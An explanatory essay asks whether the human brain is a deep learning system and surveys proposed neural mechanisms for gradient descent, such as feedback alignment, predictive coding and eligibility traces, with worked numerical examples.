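# Whether the human brain is a deep learning system, and how simulating neurons differs from deep learning

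## What it means to call the brain a deep learning system

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers build a many-layered network of simple units and train it by adjusting the strengths of its connections to reduce a measured error. The idea came partly from neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned by changing the strengths of its connections. Much larger networks now recognise images, play Go and write fluent text, and their success raises the question of whether a human being is a system of the same kind.

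Two claims are in dispute. One is that humans are deep learning systems. McClelland and Botvinick write that "human brains are deep neural networks" in *Deep Learning*, their chapter for a handbook of human memory. The other is that a computer could simulate a brain neuron by neuron even if the brain is not a deep learning system, so the possibility of simulation is little evidence of what deep learning can achieve. Some supporters of whole brain emulation (a simulation of an entire brain faithful enough to behave as the original would) think it can be done without a theory of how the brain works. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* tentatively ascribes this view to the researcher known as Davidad and the economist Robin Hanson, and argues against it. *WBE and DRL* contrasts deep learning, which mostly starts from scratch with designs that only loosely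 resemble brains, with emulation, which most discussions assume requires capturing almost every neuron.

A person can accept both claims, since they answer different questions. A program that solves equations for every neuron needs no assumption about whether the neurons follow a gradient. The second claim means that we can't conclude deep learning will match the brain just because a computer could run one. It helps to ask separately what the brain computes, how it learns, and whether anyone can copy it.

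### Networks and gradient descent

A unit in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer.

McClelland and Botvinick describe a small network that reads handwritten digits. It takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Two hidden layers recode the image, and nobody specifies what their units should stand for. The last layer gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. After five passes through 50,000 training images, the network classifies about 98% of new digits correctly.

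Hidden layers extend what a network can compute. The standard small example is exclusive-or, in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. No choice of weights running directly from the inputs to a single output unit achieves this, but adding two hidden units does. The first comes on when at least one input is on, and the second comes on only when both are. The output unit comes on when the first hidden unit is on and the second is off. A person can set these weights by hand, so the network needs no training.

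For larger problems, nobody knows how to choose the weights, so the network has to learn them. Training starts from random weights. For each example, a program compares the network's output with the right answer and computes the loss, which measures the network's error. It then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change as each weight increased. Gradient descent changes all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, then the process repeats with more examples.

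One step, on a network small enough to do by hand, shows where the difficulty lies. Take a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output, with no function applied to the sums. The input is 1, the first weight 0.5 and the second weight 2. The hidden unit therefore has activation 0.5 and the output is 1. Suppose the target is 2, and let the loss be half the squared error:

- Loss before the step: ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5
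- Gradient for the second weight: (output − target) × hidden activation = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5
- Gradient for the first weight: (output − target) × second weight × input = −1 × 2 × 1 = −2
- New weights, with a step size of 0.1: 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and 2 + 0.05 = 2.05
- New output: 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435
- Loss after the step: ½ × (1.435 − 2)² ≈ 0.16

The formula for the first weight's gradient includes the second weight, because the first connection affects the result only through the second. We therefore can't tell how to change the first weight without knowing what the second will do to the signal. Had the second weight been −2, the gradient for the first would have been +6, and reducing the error would have meant lowering the first weight instead of raising it. Working out which connections are responsible for a result is called the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it by passing the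 error backwards through the layers, using the same weights that carried the signal forwards.

Before backpropagation, researchers could apply gradient descent only to the last layer of weights. McClelland and Botvinick attribute this partly to treating neurons as either on or off, which leaves no gradient to compute for earlier layers. Continuous activations removed that obstacle, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train hidden layers. Much of the biological argument about backpropagation starts from the fact that a synapse in a brain has no obvious access to the strength of synapses further along the path.

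### Neurons and synapses

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*. A typical neuron receives chemical signals on its branches, called dendrites. Some signals push it towards firing and others hold it back. When the push is strong enough, the neuron sends a spike, a brief electrical pulse, down its long fibre, the axon, which triggers the release of chemicals at the synapses, the junctions with the next neurons. Lasting change in the strength of synapses is called synaptic plasticity, and most neuroscientists think it is a large part of the physical basis of learning.

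A unit is usually compared to a neuron, a weight to the strength of a synapse, and an activation to a firing rate (the number of spikes per second). McClelland and Botvinick call the correspondence between activation and firing rate abstract, and Tomaso Poggio of MIT told Quanta Magazine that artificial neurons are "caricatures of biological neurons". The comparison leaves out a great deal, including that some neurons excite and others inhibit, that they use different chemicals, and that slow-acting neuromodulators alter the behaviour of whole regions over seconds to minutes.

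Some of these objections apply to McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 model of the neuron but not to the units in modern networks. The historian of science Matthew Cobb, who dismisses the McCulloch and Pitts scheme as rubbish, gives the example of a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires faster the more the body stretches. Its firing rate conveys an amount rather than a yes or no. This is a fair objection to the on-off neuron of 1943, but the continuous activation of a modern unit also represents an amount. Neuromodulation is the harder case, since a standard network has no evident counterpart to it.

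The oldest explanation of what makes a synapse change, from the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949, is that a connection grows stronger when the first neuron takes part in making the second one fire. In its simplest numerical form, the change is the step size times the activities of the two neurons. Applied to the chain above, Hebb's rule raises both weights by 0.05 whatever the target is, because the target doesn't appear in the rule. This lowers the loss if the target is 2, but raises it from 0.5 to about 0.64 if the target is 0.

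The contrast between Hebb's rule and gradient descent is less clean than the arithmetic suggests. McClelland and Botvinick cite work by Ralph Linsker showing that a version of Hebb's rule maximises a neuron's tendency to respond to correlations among its inputs, under a limit on resources. One can read that as following a gradient on a quantity internal to the system. But if any rule that improves any quantity counts, almost every brain that learns would qualify, and saying that the brain does something like gradient descent would tell us little. A narrower and more informative claim is that changes deep inside the brain track, at least roughly, what would improve performance.

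### Three things "deep learning" can mean

People who argue about whether the brain is a deep learning system often use the phrase in different senses. It can mean a *class of models*, large layered networks of simple units whose behaviour depends on adjustable connection strengths. It can also mean a *way of learning*, which is reducing a loss by gradient descent. In forecasts of AI, it usually means a *recipe*, which is training a fairly simple architecture with a great deal of data and computation, and relying on that training to produce whatever was not built in.

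The hand-set exclusive-or network is a very shallow member of the class of models, but gradient descent did not produce it. The brain could similarly be a much larger layered network whose synapses follow a different rule. It could also use a good approximation to gradient descent and still not fit the recipe, because evolution had already fixed much of its wiring. Leo Kozachkov, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that his field has not settled whether the brain's training should mean a lifetime of experience or the hundreds of millions of years of evolution before it.

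In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain. He could be right and brains could still be deep neural networks, as McClelland and Botvinick say, because the transformer is only one architecture within a very wide class. His remark does count against treating a particular language model as a rough model of the cortex.

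### Levels of description

David Marr, a vision scientist, proposed three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations it uses (the patterns that encode its inputs) and the steps that transform them. The implementation level covers the physical parts. An abacus and a pocket calculator both add, so they match at the computational level. They differ at the algorithmic level because they represent numbers differently and follow different steps, and at the implementation level because one uses beads and the other uses transistors.

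On this scheme, "the brain is a deep learning system" is chiefly a claim about algorithms, and differences in hardware do not refute it. According to material from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) at MIT, those differences even make a match between the brain and an artificial network informative. If a network on silicon and a piece of cortex arrive at similar representations, it is probably because the task favours them.

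Hardware can still shape the algorithm. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) argues that this is the main reason deep learning systems look unlike brains. Some operations take few resources on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most deep learning, but many in living tissue, and vice versa, so engineering and evolution produced different architectures. The essay gives much less weight to differences in learning objective, credit assignment, or the details of the neuron. If that is right, the many visible differences between transformers and cortex are weak evidence about whether the two learn alike, though these differences alone cannot establish that hardware caused them.

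Distinguishing the levels also helps sceptics avoid an error. Knowing what a system's parts are is not enough to tell which description fits the whole, because that also depends on how the parts came to be connected. Some critics argue that a network of weighted sums cannot handle symbols or variables because weighted sums are the wrong sort of thing. But synapses do not look like symbols either, and people can do algebra. Similarly, a laptop has finite memory and is strictly a finite-state machine, yet describing it as a general-purpose computer predicts far more of what it does.

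### The algorithm and what it leaves behind

Once the digit network reaches 98% accuracy, an engineer can delete the labels, the loss and the backpropagation code, and the network will still classify digits using its fixed weights. The *learning algorithm* is the procedure that changed the weights, and the *trained network* is its product. The distinction also applies to brains, though learning and use are never as separate there because people keep learning while they act.

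Evidence about how a system learns is not automatically evidence about what it computes after learning. We can know that a language model learned by predicting the next word without knowing what its trained weights compute. Similarly, even if humans learn by repeating whatever earlier brought food or company, we could not conclude from this that humans can do physics.

Two different learning rules might produce similar circuits if a task has few good solutions, so a match between an adult brain and a trained network is weak evidence that the brain uses backpropagation. One learning rule can also produce quite different networks. Sinz (2019), in *Neuron*, attributes a system's ability to generalise from training data to its "inductive bias", the joint effect of architecture, learning rule and other features of the learner. On that account, a brain and an artificial network with the same learning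 rule could still generalise differently from the same training data.

### What the description is good for

Nearly any two things are alike in some respect, so comparing the brain to a deep learning system is informative only if the comparison is useful. One use is to predict neural recordings. Researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a network, then measure how well the network's activations predict the firing of the animal's neurons. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) report in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* that the best networks explained about 60% of the variation in responses in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, but that networks much worse at classifying images explained only 5% less. Good predictions can therefore come from features that many networks share, and don't necessarily mean that the best classifier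 works the way the brain does.

Explaining abilities is a harder test, and the most persuasive case is one where the mathematics can be fully inspected. Children learn broad distinctions, such as animal versus plant, before fine ones, such as rose versus daisy, and they tend to learn in bursts. Saxe and colleagues describe work on deep linear networks, which are larger versions of the two-weight chain above. These networks reproduce both patterns, and the work derives the patterns from the learning equations.

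The chain shows how the bursts arise. If both weights start at 0.01, with the same input of 1, target of 2 and step size of 0.1, both gradients are tiny at first because each contains the other weight as a factor. After 20 steps the output is only about 0.14, but ten steps later it is about 1.6. A network with a single weight, started at the same value, has no such plateau and reaches about 1.76 in the first 20 steps. The abrupt stage comes from depth and was not built in separately. Some other process might also produce stages, so this does not prove that children's brains follow a gradient, but it does offer a mechanism, which a correlation with neural recordings does not.

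An explanation may also cover only part of the brain. McClelland and Botvinick favour the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns gradually like a deep network, while the hippocampus and the areas around it store new facts and events quickly. They cite the patient known as HM, who had those areas removed from both sides of his brain to treat epilepsy. He could not remember a memory test minutes after taking it, yet he could still read and write, and his measured intelligence was intact. He even learned who John F. Kennedy was through frequent repetition. On this theory, deep learning describes the slow system well, but a second mechanism is needed to explain fast learning.

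The remaining use is to guide forecasts of AI, where people rely most on loose comparisons. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* compares two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 with about 1 billion parameters (mostly weights) and GPT-3 with about 100 billion, with a brain with 100 trillion. The essay calls the brain figure "the irresponsible answer", because brain function does not map neatly onto network size. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* criticises Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for assuming in a 2024 talk that an artificial neuron is computationally equivalent to a biological one, and calls such theorising simplistic. Even if brains and AI models belong to the same class, a forecast based on such comparisons still needs a way to convert between synapses and weights, and some reason to think that deep learning would find what evolution and childhood found.

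### "The same overall model class"

The strong claim and a common reply to it appear more plainly in a short exchange on the discussion site LessWrong, from about October 2017, than in most academic papers. The exchange was in the *Productive Disagreement Practice Thread*, where people practised "double crux", a method in which two opponents look for a point that would change both their minds.

One participant proposed that modern deep learning is in the "same overall model class as the brain", with few unknown unknowns left. This person granted that the learning rules differ but argued that the difference does not lead to fundamentally different behaviour. In this view, a brain and a network given the same task and the same connectome (the map of neurons and synapses) would end up with nearly the same low-level circuits. The participant's remaining points of interest were the connectome's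 architecture, the stability of the brain's learning rules, and the brain's enormous size.

Asked to explain "model class", the participant listed connections that carry signals forward, feedback that trains them, cost functions, and larger features such as layers, gating, recurrence (loops that feed activity back in) and attention. The other participant agreed that much of this happens in the brain but doubted that it is all that happens there. They said plasticity involves more than changing weights, because brains also add new neurons.

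New neurons are a weak counterexample because a network can start with spare units whose weights are zero and bring them into use later. The proponent had already made a similar point about connections that appear and disappear. Biologists also dispute how many neurons an adult human brain adds. But the general doubt still stands. A mouse's brain also has layers, feedback and adjustable synapses, so being a deep learning system cannot explain human abilities. And the proponent's condition, "given the same task and connectome", includes whatever evolution wired in as part of the connectome. Someone could accept the whole statement and still expect a network with different wiring and experience to be very unlike a person.

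The two stopped there, without finding a crux. The proposal's boldest claim was that the difference in learning rules hardly matters, but its author conceded in a footnote that nobody was sure which rule the brain uses. The footnote listed several candidates, from changes driven by the timing of spikes to local gradient descent "or even backprop".

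## Ways neurons could carry out gradient descent

Neuroscientists still don't know precisely which learning rule the brain uses, according to *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods. For about thirty years, most researchers thought backpropagation was too complicated for a brain to carry out. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) argues that newer models have overturned this view. In these models, networks of fairly simple neurons can do something close to backpropagation, but whether real neurons do so is still an open question.

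### Objections to backpropagation in the brain

Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA before turning to neuroscience, was the best-known sceptic. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* quotes him as saying in 1989 that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation". In 1987, Stephen Grossberg had described the main difficulty, which he named the *weight transport problem*. As in the two-weight chain, a hidden neuron would need an error signal already multiplied by the strength of a synapse on another cell.

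Chemical signals that move back along the axon could carry the error, but they are slow. *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces* (Raharison Ralambomihanta, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) gives their average speed as 1.31 micrometres per second. At that speed a signal takes about two minutes to travel 160 micrometres, a typical distance between connected neurons in the cortex. A separate set of axons could carry the error back much faster, but each synapse on the return path would need the same strength as the matching forward synapse. Two-way connections are more common in the cortex than chance would predict, but many pairs of neurons lack them. Even where both connections exist, something would have to keep their strengths equal.

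Errors can also be positive or negative. When the second weight in the chain was −2, the gradient for the first weight was +6, so the hidden unit's error signal was −6. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, add that under Dale's law a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, so it cannot send a positive correction at one moment and a negative one the next.

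The remaining objections concern time. The backward pass can't start until the forward pass has produced an output. Backpropagation calculates each weight change by multiplying the error by the activity that produced it, so the network has to store that activity until the error arrives. A computer keeps it in memory, but a neuron in a moving animal is already responding to something else by then.

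### Random feedback weights

In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) tried a crude way to avoid weight transport. Their method, *feedback alignment*, sends the error back through connections with fixed, random strengths. It uses the same examples and targets as backpropagation and changes the last layer of weights in the same way. The change to an earlier weight is the step size times the output error, times the random feedback weight, times the input to that synapse. The random feedback weight replaces the forward weight that backpropagation would use.

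We can repeat the training step from the chain, with an input of 1, weights of 0.5 and 2, and a target of 2, but with a fixed feedback weight of 1 where backpropagation would use the 2:

- Output error: 2 − 1 = 1
- Change in the second weight: 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, the same as before
- Change in the first weight: 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, half of what backpropagation prescribes
- New output: 0.6 × 2.05 = 1.23
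- Loss after the step: ½ × (1.23 − 2)² ≈ 0.30

The step with the wrong feedback weight also reduced the loss, but by less than backpropagation, which cut it from 0.5 to 0.16. A feedback weight with the wrong sign should do much worse, and at first it does. If the second weight starts at −2 and the feedback weight stays at 1, the loss starts at 4.5. The first weight should fall, but feedback alignment raises it, and after two steps the loss has grown to about 7.2.

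Then the trend reverses. Raising the first weight raises the hidden activity, and the rule for the second weight multiplies the error by that activity. The second weight therefore increases quickly and becomes positive on the fifth step. By the eighth step, the loss is below 0.01. This forward weight now has the same sign as the feedback weight, which is the alignment in the method's name.

In a larger network, the feedback weights form a matrix *B*, the forward weights a matrix *W*, and the output errors a vector *e*. Lillicrap and colleagues show that the feedback is useful as long as *e*ᵀ*WBe* is positive on average. This means the signal reaching the hidden layer must lie within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would send. In their simulations, the angle began near 90 degrees and soon shrank, though never to zero. On handwritten digits, the method had an error rate of 2.1%, compared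 with 2.4% for backpropagation. Its error rate was 2.4% after they randomly removed half of the forward and half of the feedback connections.

Feedback alignment therefore shows that exact weight transport is unnecessary, at least on small problems, but it doesn't solve the problem of signs. It also needs an error from the output layer, so, as *Deep Supervised Learning Using Local Errors* points out, the network must hold its state until that error is available. Strict alternation between the forward and feedback passes matters less, since Lillicrap and colleagues also trained a network of randomly firing on-off units in which both signals ran continuously and simultaneously, and it misclassified only 1.8% of digits.

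### Errors carried by separate neurons or dendrites

Predictive coding began as a theory of perception in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of another. A network built this way has *value neurons*, which hold current estimates, and *error neurons*, which hold the difference between a value and its prediction. During training, the input is held fixed at one end of the network and the target at the other. The activities in between shift until the effects of the errors on them cancel out. Each weight then changes by the step size times the error on one side of the connection times the activity on the other.

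In the chain, the first weight predicts a hidden activity of 0.5. If the output stays at the target of 2, the hidden activity settles at 0.9. The hidden error is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the output error is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. These balance because the output error is multiplied by the second weight, 2, as it passes back. The first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.04 and the second by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018. Backpropagation changed them by 0.2 and 0.05, so predictive coding takes a smaller step in a somewhat different direction.

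Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, worked out when the difference disappears. The two methods agree if the network's predictions are already correct. They nearly agree if the predictions are close, or if the output error is divided by a large number, called the variance, so that the target only slightly affects the rest of the network. With a variance of 100 in the chain, and a step size 100 times larger to compensate, the changes come to 0.19 and 0.05. In practice, a large variance wasn't needed. Networks with a variance of 1 or 100 both misclassified 1.7% to 1.8% of new handwritten digits, about the same as a standard network.

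This arrangement gives each synapse a local error signal, and the same rules apply whether or not a target is present. But every error neuron needs a one-to-one connection with its value neuron, and there is no evidence for such wiring in the neocortex. The forward and feedback weights must also match. In Whittington and Bogacz's model they receive equal changes, so they stay equal if they start equal, but how they come to start equal still needs explaining. The error neurons can also take negative values, although firing rates can't be negative.

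Predictive coding takes time to settle on an answer. Beren Millidge, whose work showed that it can come very close to backpropagation's gradients, told Quanta Magazine that a brain cannot run a hundred rounds of back-and-forth while a tiger is leaping at it, though he thought the brain could reach a rough answer quickly. Later variants reproduce backpropagation exactly, but Abel and Ullman note that critics consider their extra assumptions less biologically realistic.

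João Sacramento and colleagues proposed in 2018 that separate error neurons are unnecessary. Pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex, have one set of dendrites near the cell body and another, the *apical dendrites*, at the far end of a long trunk. In their model, forward signals arrive near the cell body. The apical dendrites receive feedback from the level above, and nearby inhibitory cells subtract a prediction of that feedback, leaving the error.

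The arithmetic matches predictive coding. With the hidden activity of the chain at 0.9, feedback from the output contributes 2 × 2 = 4, the inhibitory cell subtracts 2 × 1.8 = 3.6, and the dendrite is left with the same error of 0.4. The weight change is again this error times the incoming activity, and both are available within the neuron. But the inhibitory cells need to learn their predictions first, ideally before the rest of the network starts. In the model, one-to-one connections from the level above help them do this. The forward and feedback weights still have to correspond.

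A 2021 model by Alexandre Payeur and colleagues uses bursts, which are tight clusters of spikes. A cell's rate of spikes and bursts carries the forward signal, and feedback to the apical dendrites changes how many of these events are bursts. A recently active synapse strengthens if the cell bursts more often than its running average and weakens if it bursts less often. This avoids the sign problem because the frequency of bursts can be above or below average without being negative. The feedback connections still have to convey which neurons contributed to the error, so the model needs feedback alignment or another solution to weight transport.

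Abel and Ullman deal with signs more directly, by giving each signed quantity two channels, one for positive amounts and one for negative. An error of −6 becomes activity of 6 in the negative channel and none in the positive one. One channel strengthens a synapse and the other weakens it, each by its own activity multiplied by the incoming activity. They prove that the combined change exactly matches backpropagation's for a common class of networks, provided the forward and feedback weights are aligned. Both pathways receive the same updates, so aligned weights stay aligned. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* identifies the alignment requirement as a significant limitation that remains even in models that at least partly address other objections.

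### Errors carried as a change over time

Neurons could also signal an error through a change in their activity over time. Suppose the output neuron of the chain first settles on its prediction, 1, and then the correct answer drives it to 2. The error is the change in its activity, 1, and neither activity level is negative. Randall O'Reilly's 1996 algorithm GeneRec, short for generalized recirculation, builds on this idea. It receives an example and, slightly later, its outcome. Connections run in both directions, so a change at the output also changes the activity of each hidden neuron, roughly in proportion to its contribution to the error.

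While the network is predicting, a synapse weakens in proportion to the product of the activities of the two neurons it connects. Once the outcome is present, it strengthens in proportion to the new product. If the hidden activity stays at 0.5, the second weight of the chain loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and then gains 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1. The net increase of 0.05 matches the change from backpropagation. A smoother version of the rule multiplies the incoming activity by the rate at which the receiving neuron's activity is changing, so the synapse doesn't need separate weakening and strengthening steps.

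*Equilibrium propagation*, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio published in 2017, generalises the idea. The network first settles into a stable state with only the input present, then settles again after its output is nudged slightly towards the target. Comparing the two states gives the gradient. Whittington and Bogacz show that the temporal models, predictive coding and the dendritic model all fit this framework, because in each the activity settles by reducing a quantity called the network's energy.

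Representing errors as changes in activity over time requires neither signed activity nor a second population of neurons. But a synapse has to change differently before and after the outcome arrives, and it isn't clear what would signal the current phase. Some models use brain rhythms for this. These models also have a milder version of the weight transport problem, because two-way connections only transmit useful errors if their strengths in the two directions roughly correspond.

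O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, proposes a specific circuit for the two phases. The circuit runs through the pulvinar, which is part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with most of the cortex. Many connections of ordinary strength from higher cortical areas drive the pulvinar towards a prediction of what will happen next. A few very strong connections from lower areas, whose neurons burst every 100 to 200 milliseconds, then drive it to represent what did happen. The pulvinar sends both states back to the cortex, one after the other, and a full cycle lasts about 200 milliseconds.

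The next moment of experience supplies the target, so no teacher is needed. The bursts also determine when each phase occurs, which addresses much of the concern about a control signal. Whittington and Bogacz had made a similar observation about sensory prediction in general, where the next input always arrives.

O'Reilly's account requires synapses to detect changes in activity, and he suggests that they do this through two competing enzymes. CaMKII would track recent calcium activity quickly and strengthen the synapse, while DAPK1 would track it slowly and weaken the synapse. If activity rises from prediction to outcome, the fast signal exceeds the slow one and the synapse strengthens. If activity falls, the synapse weakens. Steady activity, however high, leaves the synapse unchanged. A 2026 laboratory result from O'Reilly and colleagues is consistent with this pattern.

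### Storing activity until the error arrives

None of these designs helps much if the error arrives seconds late. Visual feedback on a movement typically arrives tens to hundreds of milliseconds later, and rewards can take far longer. The usual proposal is an *eligibility trace*, a chemical record of a synapse's recent activity, stored at that synapse. When the error arrives, the synapse's strength changes by the error times the trace.

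A standard trace fades exponentially, so it gives the most weight to the latest event, which is probably not the one that caused the error. Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues instead simulated a chain of chemical reactions, with each stage feeding the next. With *n* stages, the weight given to activity *t* seconds ago is proportional to *t*ⁿ⁻¹*e*^(−α*t*). The weight peaks at the expected delay *T* when α is set to (*n* − 1)/*T*, and adding stages narrows the peak.

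They showed their networks a new image every 200 milliseconds. On handwritten digits, a standard trace worked with delays of up to two seconds, while longer chains kept accuracy high up to ten seconds, or 50 images. Small colour photographs were harder, and the standard trace did worse at every delay tested. On a simplified version of the game *Space Invaders*, even the best chain reached at most half the score achieved with a perfect memory. The weight changes also drifted further from the true gradient as the delay grew. Local storage seems feasible for short delays and simple tasks, but it isn't a full substitute for a computer's memory.

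*‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes another approach, in which learning is always on and neurons signal ahead of their own slow responses, so the network doesn't need to store a copy of earlier activity. This addresses delays inside the network, but learning from a late reward would still require some form of memory.

### Rules that are not backpropagation

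*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song et al., 2024) gives a second interpretation of predictive coding, called *prospective configuration*, in which its difference from backpropagation is an advantage. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the activity changes as a result. In prospective configuration, the network first finds the activity it should have had, and then the weights change to make that activity more likely next time. The equations are the same as in predictive coding. Activities change to reduce the errors, and then each weight changes by an error times an activity. In the chain, the hidden activity moved from 0.5 to 0.9 before any weight changed.

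This removes the need to imitate a separate backward pass, but the circuit still has most of the difficulties of predictive coding, including the time it takes to settle and the need for matched feedback weights. The rule differs from backpropagation in how far the activities should move before learning. The two rules coincide when the target pulls so weakly that the activities barely move, and they differ when the pull is strong.

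Hebb's rule is the most biologically straightforward candidate, but O'Reilly calls it "essentially a non-starter" for deep networks, because it gives a neuron deep in the network no information about what would have produced a better output. Like Linsker's version, the simple rule descends the gradient of an internal loss, here minus the square of the neuron's own activity. This loss falls as the neuron fires more strongly, whether or not that helps the animal achieve its goals.

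In *reward-modulated perturbation*, the brain would vary its synapses or activities at random, then release a chemical such as dopamine to broadcast whether the result was better than expected. Synapses would keep variations that coincided with an improvement. The improvement is a single number shared by the whole network, and each weight changes by the step size times that number times the weight's own random variation. The brain would not need to match feedback weights or represent individual error signals.

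The rule's estimates are noisy, as the original chain shows. Its loss falls at a rate of 2 as the first weight rises and 0.5 as the second does. If a small random variation raises both weights, the loss falls at a rate of 2.5, and the rule credits each weight with 2.5. If another trial raises the first weight and lowers the second, the loss falls at a rate of 1.5, and the rule credits the first weight with 1.5 and the second with −1.5. The estimates average to the correct rates, 2 and 0.5, but they were wrong on each trial, and the second weight's estimate had the wrong sign on the second trial.

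Each weight's estimate includes the effects of varying all the others. For *N* equally important weights that vary independently, the noise from a single trial is about √(*N* − 1) times the true value. With a million weights, the noise is about 1,000 times the true value, and averaging it down to the same size as the true value takes about a million trials. Varying neurons instead of synapses reduces the number of noise sources, but the noise still grows with the number of neurons. Lillicrap and colleagues say this is why such learning slows as networks get larger.

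A broadcast reward could still be useful alongside more targeted feedback. Pieter Roelfsema of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience proposes that attention marks the neurons responsible for an action, and that a global dopamine signal then changes only their synapses. He told Quanta Magazine that the resulting equations are basically those of backpropagation, and that the method trains deep networks only two to three times more slowly than backpropagation does. Because of the targeted feedback, the method doesn't need a million trials per step.

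### Gradient descent and backpropagation

Perturbation follows the gradient on average without sending an error backwards through the layers. Backpropagation is one way to compute a gradient, and gradient descent uses that gradient to adjust the network's weights. "The brain does backpropagation" is therefore a much stronger claim than "the brain does gradient descent", and an argument against weight transport only counts against the claim about backpropagation.

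Any learning rule that reliably lowers a loss in small steps moves at least partly along the negative gradient, however it computes those steps. For a small enough step, the change in the loss is approximately the dot product of the gradient and the step. If the loss falls, this product is negative, so the step is less than 90 degrees from the direction of steepest descent.

The table gives the angle for one step of the original chain, with a target of 2.

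| Rule | Change in first weight | Change in second weight | Angle from steepest descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0° |
| Feedback alignment, feedback weight 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 13° |
| Predictive coding, output variance 1 | 0.04 | 0.018 | 10° |
| Predictive coding, output variance 100 and larger step size | 0.19 | 0.05 | under 1° |
| Hebb's rule | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31° |

Hebb's rule qualifies here by chance, because it ignores the target. If the target were 0, its angle would be 149 degrees, while feedback alignment would reverse both of its changes and stay at 13 degrees.

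In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) take this further. They prove that any small enough step *g* that lowers a smooth loss can be written as *g* = −*M*⁻¹∇*L*, where ∇*L* is the gradient and *M* is a symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues. *M* redefines distance by stretching some directions more than others, and the rule follows the steepest path in the stretched space, which is called natural gradient descent. They also allow for temporary increases in the loss, provided it falls over some longer window, because the average loss over that window then falls steadily. The chain with the wrong feedback sign, for example, got worse for two steps before it improved.

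The theorem supports deep learning less than its title might suggest. *M* is built from the step and the gradient after the fact, so we can't use it to predict what a synapse will do. The amount of stretching *M* requires is more informative. Shoji and colleagues show that the smallest possible ratio between the most and least stretched directions is (1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|), where ψ is the angle between the step and steepest descent. This ratio is about 14 at 60 degrees and about 13,000 at 89 degrees. For the cortex, it is useful to know how small the angle is, because a brain at 89 degrees would be doing gradient descent in the weak sense while getting less than 2% of the improvement available from a step of a given size.

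### Performance on large problems

Whittington and Bogacz's review reports error rates on handwritten digits of about 2% to 3% for the contrastive, two-phase approach, about 1.7% for predictive coding and 1.96% for the dendritic model. These results show that the rules can train hidden layers, but they give little basis for comparing the rules, because nearly every method works on this small test.

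Feedback alignment falls behind backpropagation on harder problems. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* reports that feedback alignment works well in shallow networks but degrades as layers are added. Rescaling each layer's output brought the results close to backpropagation for certain architectures, but this required a complicated gradient calculation, and it is hard to see how a brain could perform it. Another method, *sign symmetry*, requires each feedback weight to have the same sign as the corresponding forward weight, but lets their sizes differ. According to Etter, it approaches the accuracy of backpropagation in some cases on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He also reports that recent forms of *target propagation*, which send back desired activities instead of errors, are increasingly comparable to backpropagation on image classification.

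Abel and Ullman found that their paired-channel network did substantially better than comparable standard networks on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the ImageNet image-recognition test. The advantage probably comes from representing activity in pairs rather than from the learning rule, because in theory the rule makes the same updates as backpropagation.

Image classification is well below the scale of current AI. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) surveys many kinds of network and finds that most of the largest demonstrated systems are trained by backpropagation or closely related methods. Even large networks of spiking neurons mostly rely on a smoothed version of the gradient. O'Reilly agrees, writing that nothing else comes close.

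The gap is real, though it is weaker evidence about brains than it looks. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that mainstream chips are much better at large batches of identical operations than at scattered local updates, so a rule that suits neurons may run badly on these chips. For example, a computer must simulate each round of settling, which a physical circuit does on its own. But hardware doesn't explain the whole gap, because the noise in random perturbation and the poor directions that feedback alignment takes in deep networks would also make a brain need more experience to learn.

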